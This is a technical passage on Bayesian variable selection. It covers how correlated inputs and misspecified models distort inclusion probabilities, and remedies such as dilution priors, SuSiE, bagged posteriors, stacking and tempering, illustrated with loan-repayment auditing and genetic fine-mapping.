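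George called the spread of probability over many similar models "dilution", and in 2010 proposed priors that compensate for it. Steel describes three types of these priors. The first groups similar models into neighbourhoods and divides the prior probability among the neighbourhoods, the second lowers the prior probability of sets of collinear inputs, and the third uses the distances between models. Economists have used the idea to give equal prior probability to theories of economic growth rather than to individual regressions, so that a theory doesn't gain support merely because it has many indicators.

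For a single cluster of k copies, Barbieri and colleagues give a simple recipe. If an ordinary input has prior inclusion probability θ₁, each copy gets

θ₂ = 1 − (1 − θ₁)^(1/k)

so that the chance of at least one copy belonging is again θ₁. With θ₁ = 0.5 and ten copies, θ₂ is 0.067. The combined probability for ten irrelevant near-copies falls from 0.61 to 0.07, close to the 0.09 for a single irrelevant input. If the copies do matter, though, each one's inclusion probability falls from 0.15 to 0.10, which makes the median probability rule even more likely to drop them.

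Penalising collinearity is less effective here. One version multiplies a subset's prior by the determinant of its inputs' correlation matrix, which for two inputs is 1 − ρ². This almost eliminates subsets with several near-copies, but each of the ten subsets with only one copy keeps its full weight, so ten irrelevant near-copies would still have a combined probability of about 0.50.

The prior that makes subset sizes equally probable also helps, and it doesn't require identifying the copies. Suppose there are ten copies and 50 other inputs, and the model includes five of those 50. The prior odds that at least one copy is included alongside those five are about 2 to 1, compared with 1,023 to 1 when all subsets are equally probable.

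None of these priors is right for every problem. Barbieri and colleagues give the example of k highly correlated genes. If a biologist believes that each gene has a separate even chance of mattering, the uniform prior is correct, and at least one gene very probably matters. If the biologist gives the group as a whole an even chance, a dilution prior is correct. They also say that the fix is clear only for an obvious cluster of copies, and much less clear for other patterns of correlation.

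### Joint inclusion and jointness

An analyst can also keep the prior and report more of the posterior. Ghosh and Ghattas (2015), in *Bayesian Variable Selection Under Collinearity*, used real and simulated data to show that assessing strongly correlated inputs individually can give a different answer from assessing them jointly. In their simulations, the joint assessment was more reliable. They attributed the conflict to posteriors with several peaks. The two income figures produce such a posterior, with one peak where only the first figure is included, another where only the second is included, and little probability on including both. Ghosh and Ghattas recommend routinely checking the correlations and reporting joint inclusion probabilities for correlated inputs alongside the individual ones.

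However, "joint inclusion" has two meanings in this literature. Barbieri and colleagues use it for the probability that at least one input in a group belongs in the model, while *BayesVarSel* (2016), the guide to a software package, uses it for the probability that two inputs both belong. For the income figures, the first probability is practically 1 and the second is 0.05.

Several measures of "jointness" summarise whether two inputs tend to appear together. Steel reviews two of them. Ley and Steel's measure divides the probability that both inputs belong by the probability that exactly one does. A value above 1 suggests that the inputs complement each other, and a value below 1 that they substitute for each other. Doppelhofer and Weeks's measure is

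ln [ P(both) · P(neither) / (P(first only) · P(second only)) ]

which is 0 if the two inclusions are independent.

| Quantity | Value for the two income figures |
|---|---|
| Probability that both belong | 0.05 |
| Probability that at least one belongs | practically 1 |
| Probability of payslip income if tax-return income is in | 0.09 |
| Probability of payslip income if tax-return income is out | practically 1 |
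| Ley and Steel's ratio | 0.05 |
| Doppelhofer and Weeks's measure | −33.8 |

The two conditional probabilities are probably the easiest to explain to a user, since they show that either figure is enough and that the second is rarely needed. The last value is harder to interpret. It is so extreme because the empty subset has a probability of about 1 in 100 trillion, which means the value mostly reflects how well income predicts repayment. The measure is undefined if an input belongs to every model. Steel also reports that Man found the measures gave substantially different results on the same data, although changing the priors made little difference.

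Readers also need the individual inclusion probabilities to interpret a joint one. In data on crime, *BayesVarSel* reports a probability of 0.22 that two measures of police spending, from successive years, both belong in the model. This could mean that either measure can stand in for the other or that neither has much support.

Ley and Steel found many pairs of substitutes in data on economic growth, though mostly among inputs that were not very important. However, checking pairs can miss the importance of a larger group. With ten near-copies and g = 100, the probability that at least one input in a given pair belongs in the model is only 0.28, so an analyst could examine all 45 pairs without seeing that the group is practically certain to matter.

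### SuSiE and credible sets

Geneticists often face this problem because people inherit neighbouring genetic variants together. A variant that affects a disease may be almost perfectly correlated with dozens that don't. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for such data called SuSiE ("sum of single effects"), which reports groups of inputs as well as a probability for each input.

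SuSiE writes the coefficients of a linear regression as a sum of L vectors:

y = X(b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L) + ε

Each vector has exactly one non-zero entry. The prior gives the position of that entry a probability πⱼ for each input j, usually the same for all, and gives its size a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ₀². If L is 1, the posterior probability that the effect belongs to input j is

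αⱼ = πⱼ · BFⱼ / Σ πᵢ · BFᵢ, summing over every input i

where BFⱼ is the Bayes factor for a regression on input j alone, compared with no inputs. If the error variance is known, it has an exact formula,

BFⱼ = √(s² / (s² + σ₀²)) × exp[ (z²/2) · σ₀² / (s² + σ₀²) ]

in which s is the standard error of the input's estimated coefficient and z is the estimate divided by s. The probabilities αⱼ add up to 1, so near-copies share them. Two equally good income figures get 0.5 each and ten get 0.1 each.

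With several effects, the algorithm updates one at a time. For each effect, it subtracts the expected contribution of the others from the outcome and computes the α values from what is left. It repeats this cycle until the values settle. An input that looked best at first only because it correlates with two relevant inputs can get a lower α in a later cycle. An input's overall inclusion probability is 1 minus the product of (1 − αⱼ) over the L effects.

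This is a variational approximation, but it assumes independence between effects instead of between inputs, so it can represent "this input or that one" within a single effect. Carbonetto and Stephens, who had documented the errors of the usual version, co-wrote SuSiE.

SuSiE forms a 95% credible set for an effect by ranking the inputs by α and adding them from the top until their α values total at least 0.95. Suppose a lender has two records of income and three of existing debt, and both income and debt predict repayment. Averaging over subsets gives inclusion probabilities of about 0.52 for each income record and 0.37 for each debt record. SuSiE with L = 2 gives one set with the two income records and another with the three debt records. The sets show that repayment depends on at least one input in each, which is hard to see from five middling probabilities. For the original loan data,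 where income has an R-squared of 0.50 and neighbourhood wealth 0.46, the α values would be about 0.98 and 0.02, and the set would contain only income.

Users normally don't know how many effects there are, so they set L higher than they expect to need. A superfluous effect has little left to fit, and its probability spreads over most of the inputs. SuSiE therefore discards sets with low "purity", which is the smallest absolute correlation between any two members. The default threshold of 0.5 is a convention, and it can remove a set that does contain a relevant input. Users can run simulations with known answers to check whether the stated 95% of reported sets contain a relevant input.

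A credible set also doesn't show how many of its members matter. If repayment depended on both income figures, SuSiE would usually still report one set, because the first effect would leave almost nothing for a second to explain.

### Are split probabilities honest?

For question A, which inputs predict the outcome, there is a good case that these probabilities are honest. If one of two income figures is the real predictor and the records fit both equally well, an analyst has no basis for preferring either. Over many such pairs, claims with a probability of 0.52 would be true about half of the time. A method that put 0.98 on one figure would look more decisive but be wrong in half of the cases. The low value of 0.15 among ten copies is reasonable for the same reason, since any of the other nine could be the real predictor instead. It misleads only if a reader takes it to mean that income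 probably doesn't matter.

The argument assumes that only one of the copies is relevant, which is often false. Payslips and tax returns may both be imperfect measurements of what the applicant earns. If their errors are independent, the best regression uses both figures equally, because averaging them cancels some of the error. With a correlation of 0.99, this raises R-squared from 0.50 to only 0.5025. In 100 records with g = 100, the probability that both belong is 0.06, even though both do. With g = n, the subset with both becomes more probable than either figure alone only at about 1,450 records. A probability near one half for each figure then results from the penalty on extra inputs, and it reflects uncertainty about which figure to use when there was no need to choose between them.

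For question B, which inputs this trained model uses, the answer again depends on how the lender trained f. Suppose 100 lenders apply the lasso to the same records, and each model keeps one of the two figures at random. About 50 of the models use payslip income, so 0.52 is well calibrated. If the lenders instead use the elastic net and it spreads the weight across both figures, all 100 models use payslip income and 0.52 is far too low.

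The 0.52 is arguably the best answer for an outsider who has seen only the records and can't get access to the model. An auditor who can run f has much better evidence available, so reporting 0.52 would make the question seem unresolved when the audit was incomplete.

Even the model's scores for past applicants can be enough to show which input it uses. Suppose f returns payslip income exactly and ignores the tax return. A deterministic model has no noise to hide small differences between the inputs, so 100 scores favour payslip income by more than 10^23 to 1 when the two income figures have a correlation of 0.99, and by about 8,000 to 1 at 0.999. But if f is curved and the best linear surrogate explains only 90% of its variance, the odds at 0.999 drop to about 2 to 1. If the two figures are identical for every past applicant, an auditor can't tell from the scores which one the model uses.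 In all of these cases, the auditor can find out by changing one figure and holding the other fixed.

Sometimes the auditor doesn't need to separate correlated inputs. If a model uses some record of income, it rarely matters to an applicant whether the figure came from a payslip or a tax return, so a credible set containing both is enough. But a fair-lending auditor does need to know whether the model uses income or neighbourhood wealth, because income is an ordinary measure of ability to repay, while neighbourhood wealth may be a proxy for race. Their correlation of 0.95 is far above SuSiE's purity threshold, so if they fitted equally well, a credible set containing both would pass the purity check without showing which one the model uses.

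## What happens when every candidate model is wrong

Bayes' rule divides probability among the analyst's candidate models, and the shares add up to 1 even if none of the models describes how borrowers repay. This situation, called misspecification, is the usual one, since real repayment doesn't follow a straight line in income with normally distributed errors. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) points out that more data generally doesn't remove the effect of a wrong model, though it does reduce the influence of the prior, so collecting more records doesn't help much.

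### The posterior settles on the closest candidate

With enough records, the posterior favours the candidate closest to the true process, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the log of the probability that the true process gives a record minus the log of the probability that the candidate gives it, averaged over the records that the true process could produce. It is 0 if the candidate matches the process exactly and positive otherwise. If one candidate's divergence is only 0.001 smaller than another's, 10,000 records typically favour it by a factor of about e^10, or 22,000 to 1.

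Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that in large samples the posterior concentrates on a set that depends on the model, the prior and the true process. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it can contain several values if the model is wrong, and the posterior may then never settle on one of them.

For linear regressions with normal errors, the closest candidate is the one with the highest R-squared in the whole population, and it can have the wrong inputs. Suppose repayment depends only on the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount, and that this explains half of the variance in repayment. The lender records income in dollars, which has a correlation of 0.84 with its logarithm. Neighbourhood wealth has no effect on repayment, but it has a correlation of 0.90 with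 the logarithm of income. The results below are for 100 typical records, with g = 100 and equal prior probability for every subset of inputs.

| Subset | R² | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 0 | about 0 |
| Income in dollars | 0.357 | 0.010 |
| Neighbourhood wealth | 0.405 | 0.432 |
| Both | 0.436 | 0.559 |

Income, the only input that matters, gets an inclusion probability of 0.57, and neighbourhood wealth gets 0.99. With 1,000 records and g = 1,000, both probabilities are practically 1. The analyst would then be almost certain of the false claim that neighbourhood wealth helps predict repayment once income is known. Wealth improves these models only because they fit a straight line to income in dollars, and wealth makes up for the resulting error. Adding the logarithm of income to the candidate inputs would fix this.

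This caveat applies to proofs that inclusion probabilities work under misspecification. Rossell (2018), in *Concentration of posterior probabilities and normalized L0 criteria in regression*, defines the optimal model as the smallest one that minimises the divergence, and studies how the posterior concentrates on it. *Additive Bayesian variable selection under censoring and misspecification* (2019) proves a similar result for models of survival times. In large samples, keeping the inputs whose inclusion probability exceeds any fixed threshold selects the optimal subset, even if the family of models is wrong. In the example above, the optimal subset contains both inputs, so the method would mislead the lender even though it satisfies the theorem. Franssen (2025), in a contributed discussion on *Model uncertainty and missing data*, adds that severe misspecification can make variable selection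 inconsistent by biasing the coefficients.

### When two wrong models fit equally well

Berk's set can contain more than one model, and the effect is easiest to see in an example without inputs. Suppose exactly half of all borrowers repay, and an analyst gives equal prior probability to two candidate models, one in which 80% repay and one in which 20% do. Both models are wrong by the same amount.

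Each borrower who repays multiplies the odds for the 80% model by four, and each one who doesn't divides them by four. The odds therefore depend only on the difference between the number who repay and the number who don't. A difference of four gives odds of 256 to 1. The difference is typically about 10 among 100 borrowers and about 100 among 10,000. Which model comes out ahead is a matter of luck, and the chance that its posterior probability exceeds 0.99 is 76% with 100 borrowers and 98% with 10,000.

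*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) proves, for a wide class of models, that when two wrong models fit independent records equally well, the posterior probability of the first tends to be close to 0 or 1 in large samples, with an equal chance of each, rather than close to 1/2. This happens because the log of the odds is a sum of n terms that average 0, so its typical size grows with the square root of n, and any value beyond about ±5 already means near certainty. As records accumulate, the posterior can keep swinging between the two models.

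Exact ties are rare, but the theorem also covers near-ties. Let η be the expected log odds in favour of the better model, divided by their standard deviation. Nearly all the posterior probability goes to the better model with probability Φ(η), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and to the worse model otherwise. At η = 2, the worse model receives nearly all the posterior probability in about one data set in 44.

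Yang and Zhu (2018) had proved a more limited version of the result. They wanted to explain why biologists who used Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees kept finding strong support for conflicting trees from slightly different data or assumptions.

The two nearly identical records of income in the previous section instead shared the probability, at about 0.52 each. This happened because regressions on near-copies make almost the same prediction for every borrower, so each borrower's data barely changes the odds between them. The coin flip happens only when models fit equally well overall but disagree about individual cases.

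### An experiment in which the wrong inputs win

Huggins and Miller tested their theory on variable selection. They generated data with ten inputs, in which the outcome was the cube of input 5 plus normal noise with variance 1. The other nine inputs had no effect. The correlation between inputs was 0.95 for neighbours and fell with distance, to 0.27 between inputs 1 and 10. The candidates were linear regressions with at most two inputs, so none could represent the cube. Each input had a prior inclusion probability of 0.1 before the two-input limit was applied. They repeated the experiment 50 times at each of several sample sizes, from 50 records to 50,000.

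In large samples, the posterior concentrated on inputs 2 and 3 in about half of the data sets and on inputs 7 and 8 in the rest. Only input 5, which was in neither pair, produced the outcome. An analyst with one of these data sets would have reported inclusion probabilities near 1 for two irrelevant inputs and near 0 for input 5. Another analyst with fresh data from the same process would have had about an even chance of reporting the other irrelevant pair just as confidently.

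The design implies these values of R-squared for the best linear fits:

| Inputs in the regression | R² in the population |
|---|---|
| 5 alone | 0.390 |
| 4 and 5, or 5 and 6 | 0.471 |
| 2 and 3, or 7 and 8 | 0.478 |

The cube of input 5 would give 0.976. The pairs containing input 5 are only slightly worse than the winners, but at 50,000 records the expected log odds against them are about 290.

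The explanation is how Huggins and Miller generated the inputs. The even-numbered inputs follow normal distributions. The odd-numbered ones are normal values multiplied by a random scale that they share within each record, which gives them heavier tails (more extreme values). When the scale is large, input 5 and especially its cube tend to be extreme. The gap between an odd input and its even neighbour is also larger in those records, so it contains information about the cube that a straight line in input 5 misses. The best fit with inputs 2 and 3 is about 11.2 times input 3 minus 7.8 times input 2.

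The result therefore depended on both the distribution of the inputs and the limit of two inputs. If all ten inputs had been jointly normal, the best linear fit would have used input 5 alone, despite the cube. When Huggins and Miller allowed only one input, the posterior concentrated on input 5. Their algebra shows that with no limit, the best linear fit generally gives every input a non-zero coefficient. In large samples, the posterior would then probably include input 5, but also many inputs that have no effect.

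The researchers also ran a version with 20 inputs, in which the outcome was the sum of the cubes of inputs 6 and 13 plus noise. The best pair of inputs was 7 and 13. The inclusion probability of input 13 converged to 1, but those of inputs 5 and 7, both irrelevant, were sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. When they weakened the correlations, the correct pair became the best one and the instability disappeared.

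Few real data sets will combine these features as neatly as this artificial design does, but each feature is common. Incomes have heavy tails, lenders' inputs are correlated, effects are often curved, and analysts limit the size of their models to keep them readable.

### What makes model probabilities overconfident

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, worked out how much the evidence would vary from one data set to another. They compared two wrong linear regressions under the g-prior, with the same known error variance. If B is the Bayes factor between them, its logarithm has variance

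(σ*²/σ²) · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/σ² + ½ · (σ*²/σ²)² · ‖H₁ − H₂‖²

Here σ² is the error variance the models assume, and σ*² is the actual error variance. The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ are the two models' best approximations to the true averages, and ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² is the sum of their squared differences over all records. H₁ and H₂ are the matrices that turn the observed outcomes into each model's fitted values. The last term is large when the models are flexible in different ways.

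The formula shows three sources of overconfidence. The variance is high if the models approximate the truth in different ways, if they have a lot of flexibility that they don't share, or if they assume less noise than there is. The formula doesn't directly include how wrong the models are, but this matters because models that are all far from the truth can also be far from each other.

A version of the loan example shows how large the first effect is. Suppose income and neighbourhood wealth contribute equally to repayment and each gives an R-squared of 0.50 by itself. The analyst considers only the two single-input regressions, which are then equally wrong. With 100 records, the formula gives these results:

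| Correlation between the inputs | Standard deviation of the log Bayes factor | Chance that one model gets over 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 3.1 | 48% |
| 0.50 | 8.2 | 79% |

Since the average log Bayes factor is 0 in every row, any strong preference is due to chance. The preferences are strongest when the inputs are least alike, because the two regressions then make different predictions for more borrowers.

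Oelrich and colleagues found the same problem in published research. Their first case was the Smets–Wouters model, which describes seven macroeconomic series and is a starting point for many central banks. Its creators had compared a base version with eight variants, and one variant received a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and recomputed the probabilities. A model exceeded 0.99 in only 35% of the resamples, and the winners were spread over five models. The model's creators also seem to have distrusted the 0.99, since they kept using the base version, whose probability was 0.01.

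The second case used brain scans of 25 people listening to speech. The published analysis gave a probability of 1.00 that the sound signal entered a three-region network through one particular region. Some of the resamples gave equally conclusive results for a different region.

Oelrich and colleagues expect variable selection to suffer less from this problem because the candidate models overlap. A regression on income and one on income and wealth make mostly similar predictions, so the evidence for one over the other varies less. The full list of subsets also includes models that combine the inputs of competing models. In the last row of the table above, a regression on both inputs would fit much better than a regression on either one alone. If the analyst included it, the posterior would concentrate on it and stop flipping.

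The ten-input experiment shows the limits of this reassurance. Each model could use only two inputs, so no candidate could combine the winning pairs. The pairs shared no input, but their best predictions had a correlation of 0.91. Such similar predictions can delay a confident but arbitrary choice between the pairs, but they can't prevent it, because the remaining differences add up over enough records.

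### Averaging over resampled data

Huggins and Miller's remedy is the bagged posterior, or "BayesBag". It works as follows:

1. Draw M records at random, with replacement, from the N available.
2. Compute the posterior probabilities of the candidate models as usual, treating the drawn records as the data.
3. Repeat this B times, typically about 100.
4. Average the results.

An input's bagged inclusion probability is the average of its inclusion probabilities over the B resamples. The idea comes from biologists working on evolutionary trees in 2002 and 2003, and Peter Bühlmann named it in 2014.

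The example with two wrong models shows what this achieves. Suppose 5,050 of 10,000 borrowers repaid in one sample and 4,950 in another. Both results are unremarkable when the true repayment rate is one half. The table gives the probability of the model in which 80% of borrowers repay.

| Method | 5,050 repaid | 4,950 repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | practically 1 | practically 0 |
| Bagged, M = 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
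| Bagged, M = 6,310 (N^0.95) | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Bagged, M = 1,000 (N^0.75) | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The ordinary posterior gives odds of about 10^60 to 1 in opposite directions. Bagging brings the two sets of odds closer together, and smaller resamples bring them even closer.

Huggins and Miller proved that, for two equally good models and M = N, the bagged probability is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. This is better than a coin flip, but one data set in five will still give a model a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1. If M grows more slowly than N but faster than the square root of N, the bagged probability converges to 1/2, regardless of the prior.

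Bagging also reduces the risk of strongly favoring the worse model when two models are nearly tied. For η = 2 and M = N, the paper's formula implies that the better model gets a bagged probability below 0.1 in about 5 data sets out of 10,000. The ordinary posterior puts nearly all its probability on the worse model in about 230 out of 10,000. (The paper's text gives 7 in 100,000 for the bagged case, which doesn't match its formula.)

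Resampling can make the results too cautious when the models are right. In simulations in which a candidate had generated the data, smaller resamples pulled the inclusion probabilities towards their prior values, while resamples of N^0.95 or more records gave results similar to the ordinary posterior. Huggins and Miller therefore recommend N^0.95 as the default, and N^0.75 if the models are badly wrong and there are enough data. Smaller resamples also have to be repeated more times to use every record. With 10,000 records and resamples of M = 1,000, about 140 repetitions make it 99% probable that every record appears at least once.

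To choose between these sizes, they compute a mismatch index. The analyst fits a regression with all the inputs and finds the variance of a coefficient under the ordinary posterior, v, and under the bagged posterior with M = N, v*. If the regression is correct, v* should be about twice v in large samples. The index is

1 − 2v/v*

The index is near 0 if nothing seems wrong and approaches 1 as the ordinary posterior becomes more overconfident. For example, it is 0.5 if v* is four times v. It is undefined if v* doesn't exceed v, which can indicate severe mismatch or coefficients that the data can't determine. The analyst uses the highest value among the coefficients and switches to the smaller resamples if that value reaches 0.3 and there are enough data.

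Huggins and Miller applied the method to four real data sets:

| Data | Records | Inputs | Mismatch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 20,650 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Boston housing | 506 | 13 | 0.62 |
| Diabetes | 442 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Residential building | 371 | 105 | undefined |

Huggins and Miller split the California data into five parts and the other datasets into three, then computed inclusion probabilities for each part. The bagged probabilities generally differed less between parts than the ordinary ones and were closer to those from the full data. Using the smallest resamples gave noticeably more cautious probabilities, and Huggins and Miller consider this extra caution worthwhile for data like the California set. No one knows the correct inputs for these data, so the test measures agreement, not accuracy.

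The ten-input experiment does have a known answer, which is that input 5 matters. With resamples of N or N^0.95, the bagged inclusion probabilities of inputs 2, 3, 7 and 8 varied roughly evenly between 0 and 1 in large samples. With N^0.75 or less, they were much more stable, and inputs 4, 5 and 6 gained probability. Bagging therefore gave some credit back to input 5, because smaller resamples can't separate the winning pairs from the slightly worse ones that contain it. However, the method couldn't identify input 5 as deserving more credit than inputs 4 and 6.

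Bagging greatly increased agreement in a test on evolutionary trees. Huggins and Miller split the genetic data for 13 whale species and a hippopotamus into halves and compared the sets of trees that held 99% of the posterior probability for each half. Under the simplest model of DNA change, the two sets did not overlap when the ordinary posterior was used. With the bagged posterior and M = N, they shared between 21% and 32% of the probability.

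The method requires about 100 times as much computation as a single posterior, although the resamples can run in parallel. The theory covers only independent records, so it doesn't apply directly to time series.

### Agreement between data sets as a standard

Huggins and Miller (2023) later made reproducibility a formal requirement in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*. If two analysts with independent data each construct a valid 95% interval for the same quantity, both intervals contain it with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, so the intervals must overlap at least that often. The requirement doesn't depend on which model is true, or on whether any is.

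The ordinary posterior can fail this criterion badly. In one example, the data had a standard deviation of 5 but the model assumed 1. In large samples, the 95% intervals from two independent data sets then have only about a 42% chance of overlapping. In a simulation of six data sets with 100 observations each, five of the six ordinary intervals missed the true mean, while all six bagged intervals contained it.

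*Variational bagging* (2025) reports that bagged intervals for a model's parameters are too wide when the resample size M equals the data set size N, and describes how to choose M to bring them closer to the correct width. This tuning needs a target, which here is how much the estimate actually varies between data sets. An equivalent target for an inclusion probability is harder to find when two sets of inputs are equally good.

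Huggins and Miller also point out that their requirement is necessary but not sufficient. Analysts who all report the same interval whatever the data will always agree. Assigning every input an inclusion probability of 0.5 would pass a similar test.

### Choosing weights for prediction

Stacking drops the idea that a model's weight is the probability that the model is true. It chooses the weights that make the combined forecast as accurate as possible on records left out of the fitting. In its usual form, it maximises

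Σᵢ log [ Σₖ wₖ · p(yᵢ | the other records, model k) ]

where the weights wₖ are at least 0 and add up to 1. In the example with 5,050 repayments, stacking gives a weight of 0.51 to the model that says 80% repay and 0.49 to the other. The combined forecast is then 50.5%, the observed share. The ordinary posterior would in effect forecast 80%, which is much worse.

Recent work uses stacking where no one expects any candidate to be correct. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) applies it to a system in which a language model writes the candidate statistical models. ("M-open" means that the true model is not among the candidates.) There is no reason to think that any of these models is true, and ordinary averaging can put nearly all the weight on a single wrong one. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) considers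 stacking for neural networks for the same reason. *A Unified Framework for Multiple Exposure Distributed Lag Non-Linear Models* (2026) uses it to combine models of air pollution's effects on health.

The total stacking weight of all the models that contain income measures how much those models contribute to the best combined forecast, and is not an inclusion probability. A model can receive weight because it corrects other models' errors, even if its inputs have no effect on repayment. If two models make identical predictions, stacking can divide the weight between them in any proportion without changing the forecast, so the totals for their inputs are arbitrary.

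Predictively oriented posteriors apply a similar idea to continuous parameters. Bayes' rule can be described as an optimisation in which the ordinary posterior balances closeness to the prior against the average log score of the individual models. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) replaces that average score with the log score of the averaged forecast. Both versions concentrate on the true parameter value if the model is correct. But if the model is wrong in a way that averaging can correct, the new posterior stays spread out however many records there are. McLatchie and colleagues describe each parameter value's weight as reflecting the share of the data that it explains best.

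In the repayment example, the new posterior would also end up near 0.51 and 0.49. More records wouldn't remove this split, because neither model alone can describe the borrowers. Comparing the two posteriors can therefore help detect a wrong model. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) made this comparison for estimates of how fast seismic waves travel underground. The posteriors were almost identical when the model had the sensors in the right places and clearly different when it didn't. The comparison can give an analyst reason to distrust a set of inclusion probabilities, but it doesn't supply better ones.

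### Giving the data less weight

Tempering applies Bayes' rule with the likelihood raised to a power w, usually below 1. At w = 0.5, each record counts as half a record. This widens the posterior, which can help if the ordinary posterior for a coefficient is too narrow.

However, tempering doesn't change which model is closest to the truth, and a fixed w only delays the coin flip. With 5,050 repayments and w = 0.1, the odds for the 80% model fall from about 10^60 to about a million to 1. At w = 0.01 they are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80, but with a hundred times as many borrowers they would typically return to about a million to 1. Jewson also notes that a single value of w can't generally correct the uncertainty of every parameter at once.

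Choosing w is itself a problem. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, studied a rule that picks the smallest w at which simulated data look compatible with the real data. For linear regression with normal errors, unknown variance and a standard uninformative prior, Le proved that the test behind the rule doesn't depend on the data. The rule's choice depends only on the number of records, the number of inputs, the test's threshold and the list of values to try. It usually picked the smallest value on the list. In one set of simulations, the resulting 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of new outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from choosing w on held-out data. The proof doesn't apply to informative priors or other kinds of model, but Le warns that the rule isn't necessarily reliable there either.

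Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, compare models by how close each is to the true process, rather than by the probability that each is true. They calculate the log probability that each candidate gives to each record and treat these numbers as a new data set. Each model's average estimates its closeness to the true process, up to a constant shared by all the models. Standard methods then give the uncertainty of the differences between these averages.

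The analyst sets a tolerance and picks the simplest model within it, or the best-fitting one if several are equally simple. The tolerance can be expressed as the share of the possible improvement over a baseline that the analyst is willing to give up. In a dataset of 4,215 galaxy velocities, the ordinary posterior used more clusters as the data grew, reaching between 10 and 25 at 4,000 galaxies. The new method used more than eight clusters only if the analyst would give up less than 1% of the improvement.

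Each model gets a score between 0 and 1, and the scores don't have to add up to 1. If several models tie for best, all their scores approach 1 as the data grow, so the tie is visible. With 5,050 repayments, the two wrong models would score about 0.95 and 0.49. In the ten-input experiment, the pair of inputs 2 and 3 and the pair of inputs 7 and 8 would both eventually score near 1 with a strict tolerance. An analyst willing to give up at least 24% of the improvement would get input 5 alone, because it is the best single input, but the data can't establish that 24% is the right amount to give up.

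### Why a stable answer may not describe the trained model

All these methods compute weights from a table of inputs and outcomes. If the outcomes are repayment records, bagging, stacking or tempering would still give identical results for the two lenders with identical records, even though one lender's model uses income and the other's uses neighbourhood wealth.

Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position*, argue for treating a posterior only as a set of weights for an ensemble of models, and for checking its uncertainty by counting how often its intervals contain new outcomes. This is a sensible test of a lender's repayment forecasts, but the lender can't learn from it which inputs f uses.

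Greater stability can even make an answer about f worse. Suppose 50 lenders each have 50,000 records from the process in the ten-input experiment, and each deploys the most probable regression with at most two inputs. About half of the deployed models use inputs 2 and 3, the rest use 7 and 8, and none uses input 5. Each lender's ordinary posterior puts almost all its probability on the inputs its deployed model uses, which is correct because the lender chose the model using that posterior. A bagged posterior would put less probability on those inputs and, with small resamples, would move some to inputs 4, 5 and 6, which the model doesn't use. Bagging better reflects which models a lender might have deployed with other samples, so it comes closer to answering question C (which inputs other possible models would use) than question B.

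Fitting the candidates to the outputs of f makes the calculation depend on the trained model, but the candidates can still be wrong, as with the linear surrogate that missed a product. Suppose f returns the cube of input 5, and an auditor runs it on the lender's past applicants, whose inputs are distributed as in the experiment. Removing the noise doesn't change the ranking of the regressions. A surrogate limited to at most two inputs would again select 2 and 3 or 7 and 8, and bagging would spread the probability over pairs that mostly exclude input 5.

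If the auditor instead draws the ten inputs independently, only input 5 correlates with the output, and even a linear surrogate will identify it.

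## How well inclusion probabilities have matched known answers

Theory shows how inclusion probabilities can go wrong, but most of the evidence on how often they do in practice comes from genetics. A genome-wide study first finds a region of DNA associated with a trait such as height. Because neighbouring variants are highly correlated, hundreds of them can be associated with the trait even if only a few affect it. A second analysis, called fine-mapping, gives each variant an inclusion probability, which geneticists read as the probability that the variant is causal.

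Nobody knows the causal variants for most real traits, so researchers either test calibration on simulated traits with known causes or check whether the results stay the same when they add more people to the study.

### Fine-mapping with more people

Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects*, studied ten traits, including height, bone density and cholesterol, in 366,194 people from the UK Biobank, a large health database. They fine-mapped each trait in the full cohort and in random subsamples of 100,000. Their replication failure rate is the share of variants with a probability above 0.9 in a subsample whose probability was below 0.1 in the full cohort.

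In a 2022 preprint, Cui and colleagues tested SuSiE, which adds up single effects, and FINEMAP, which searches for well-supported subsets of variants and averages over them. The preprint also gives figures for two simpler methods. ABF assumes that each region has one causal variant. COJO-ABF separates a region's associations by regression, then applies ABF to each.

| Method | Failure rate in the UK Biobank | Rate for comparison |
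|---|---|---|
| SuSiE | 15% | 1.8%, implied by its own probabilities |
| FINEMAP | 12% | 2.0%, implied by its own probabilities |
| COJO-ABF | 11% | 2.6%, in idealised simulations |
| ABF | 17% | 12%, in idealised simulations |

SuSiE's most confident claims failed to replicate in the full cohort about eight times as often as its probabilities implied, and FINEMAP's about six times as often. Because the full-cohort results could themselves be wrong, Cui and colleagues also checked whether the variants lie in DNA with a known function. The 116 that failed were in such DNA less often than the 703 that kept a probability above 0.9, which suggests that many of the 116 were false. But they were there more often than variants in general, so the full-cohort analysis probably missed some causal variants.

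For height, the researchers tested several other explanations for the failures. Allowing up to 50 causal variants per region instead of 10 didn't change which variants failed. The failures were also spread across many regions rather than concentrated in a few difficult ones. In ten further subsamples, 88 regions had at least one failure, but only five had failures in more than half of the subsamples. This pattern is consistent with a posterior that, partly by chance, gives high probability to one explanation when others fit about equally well.

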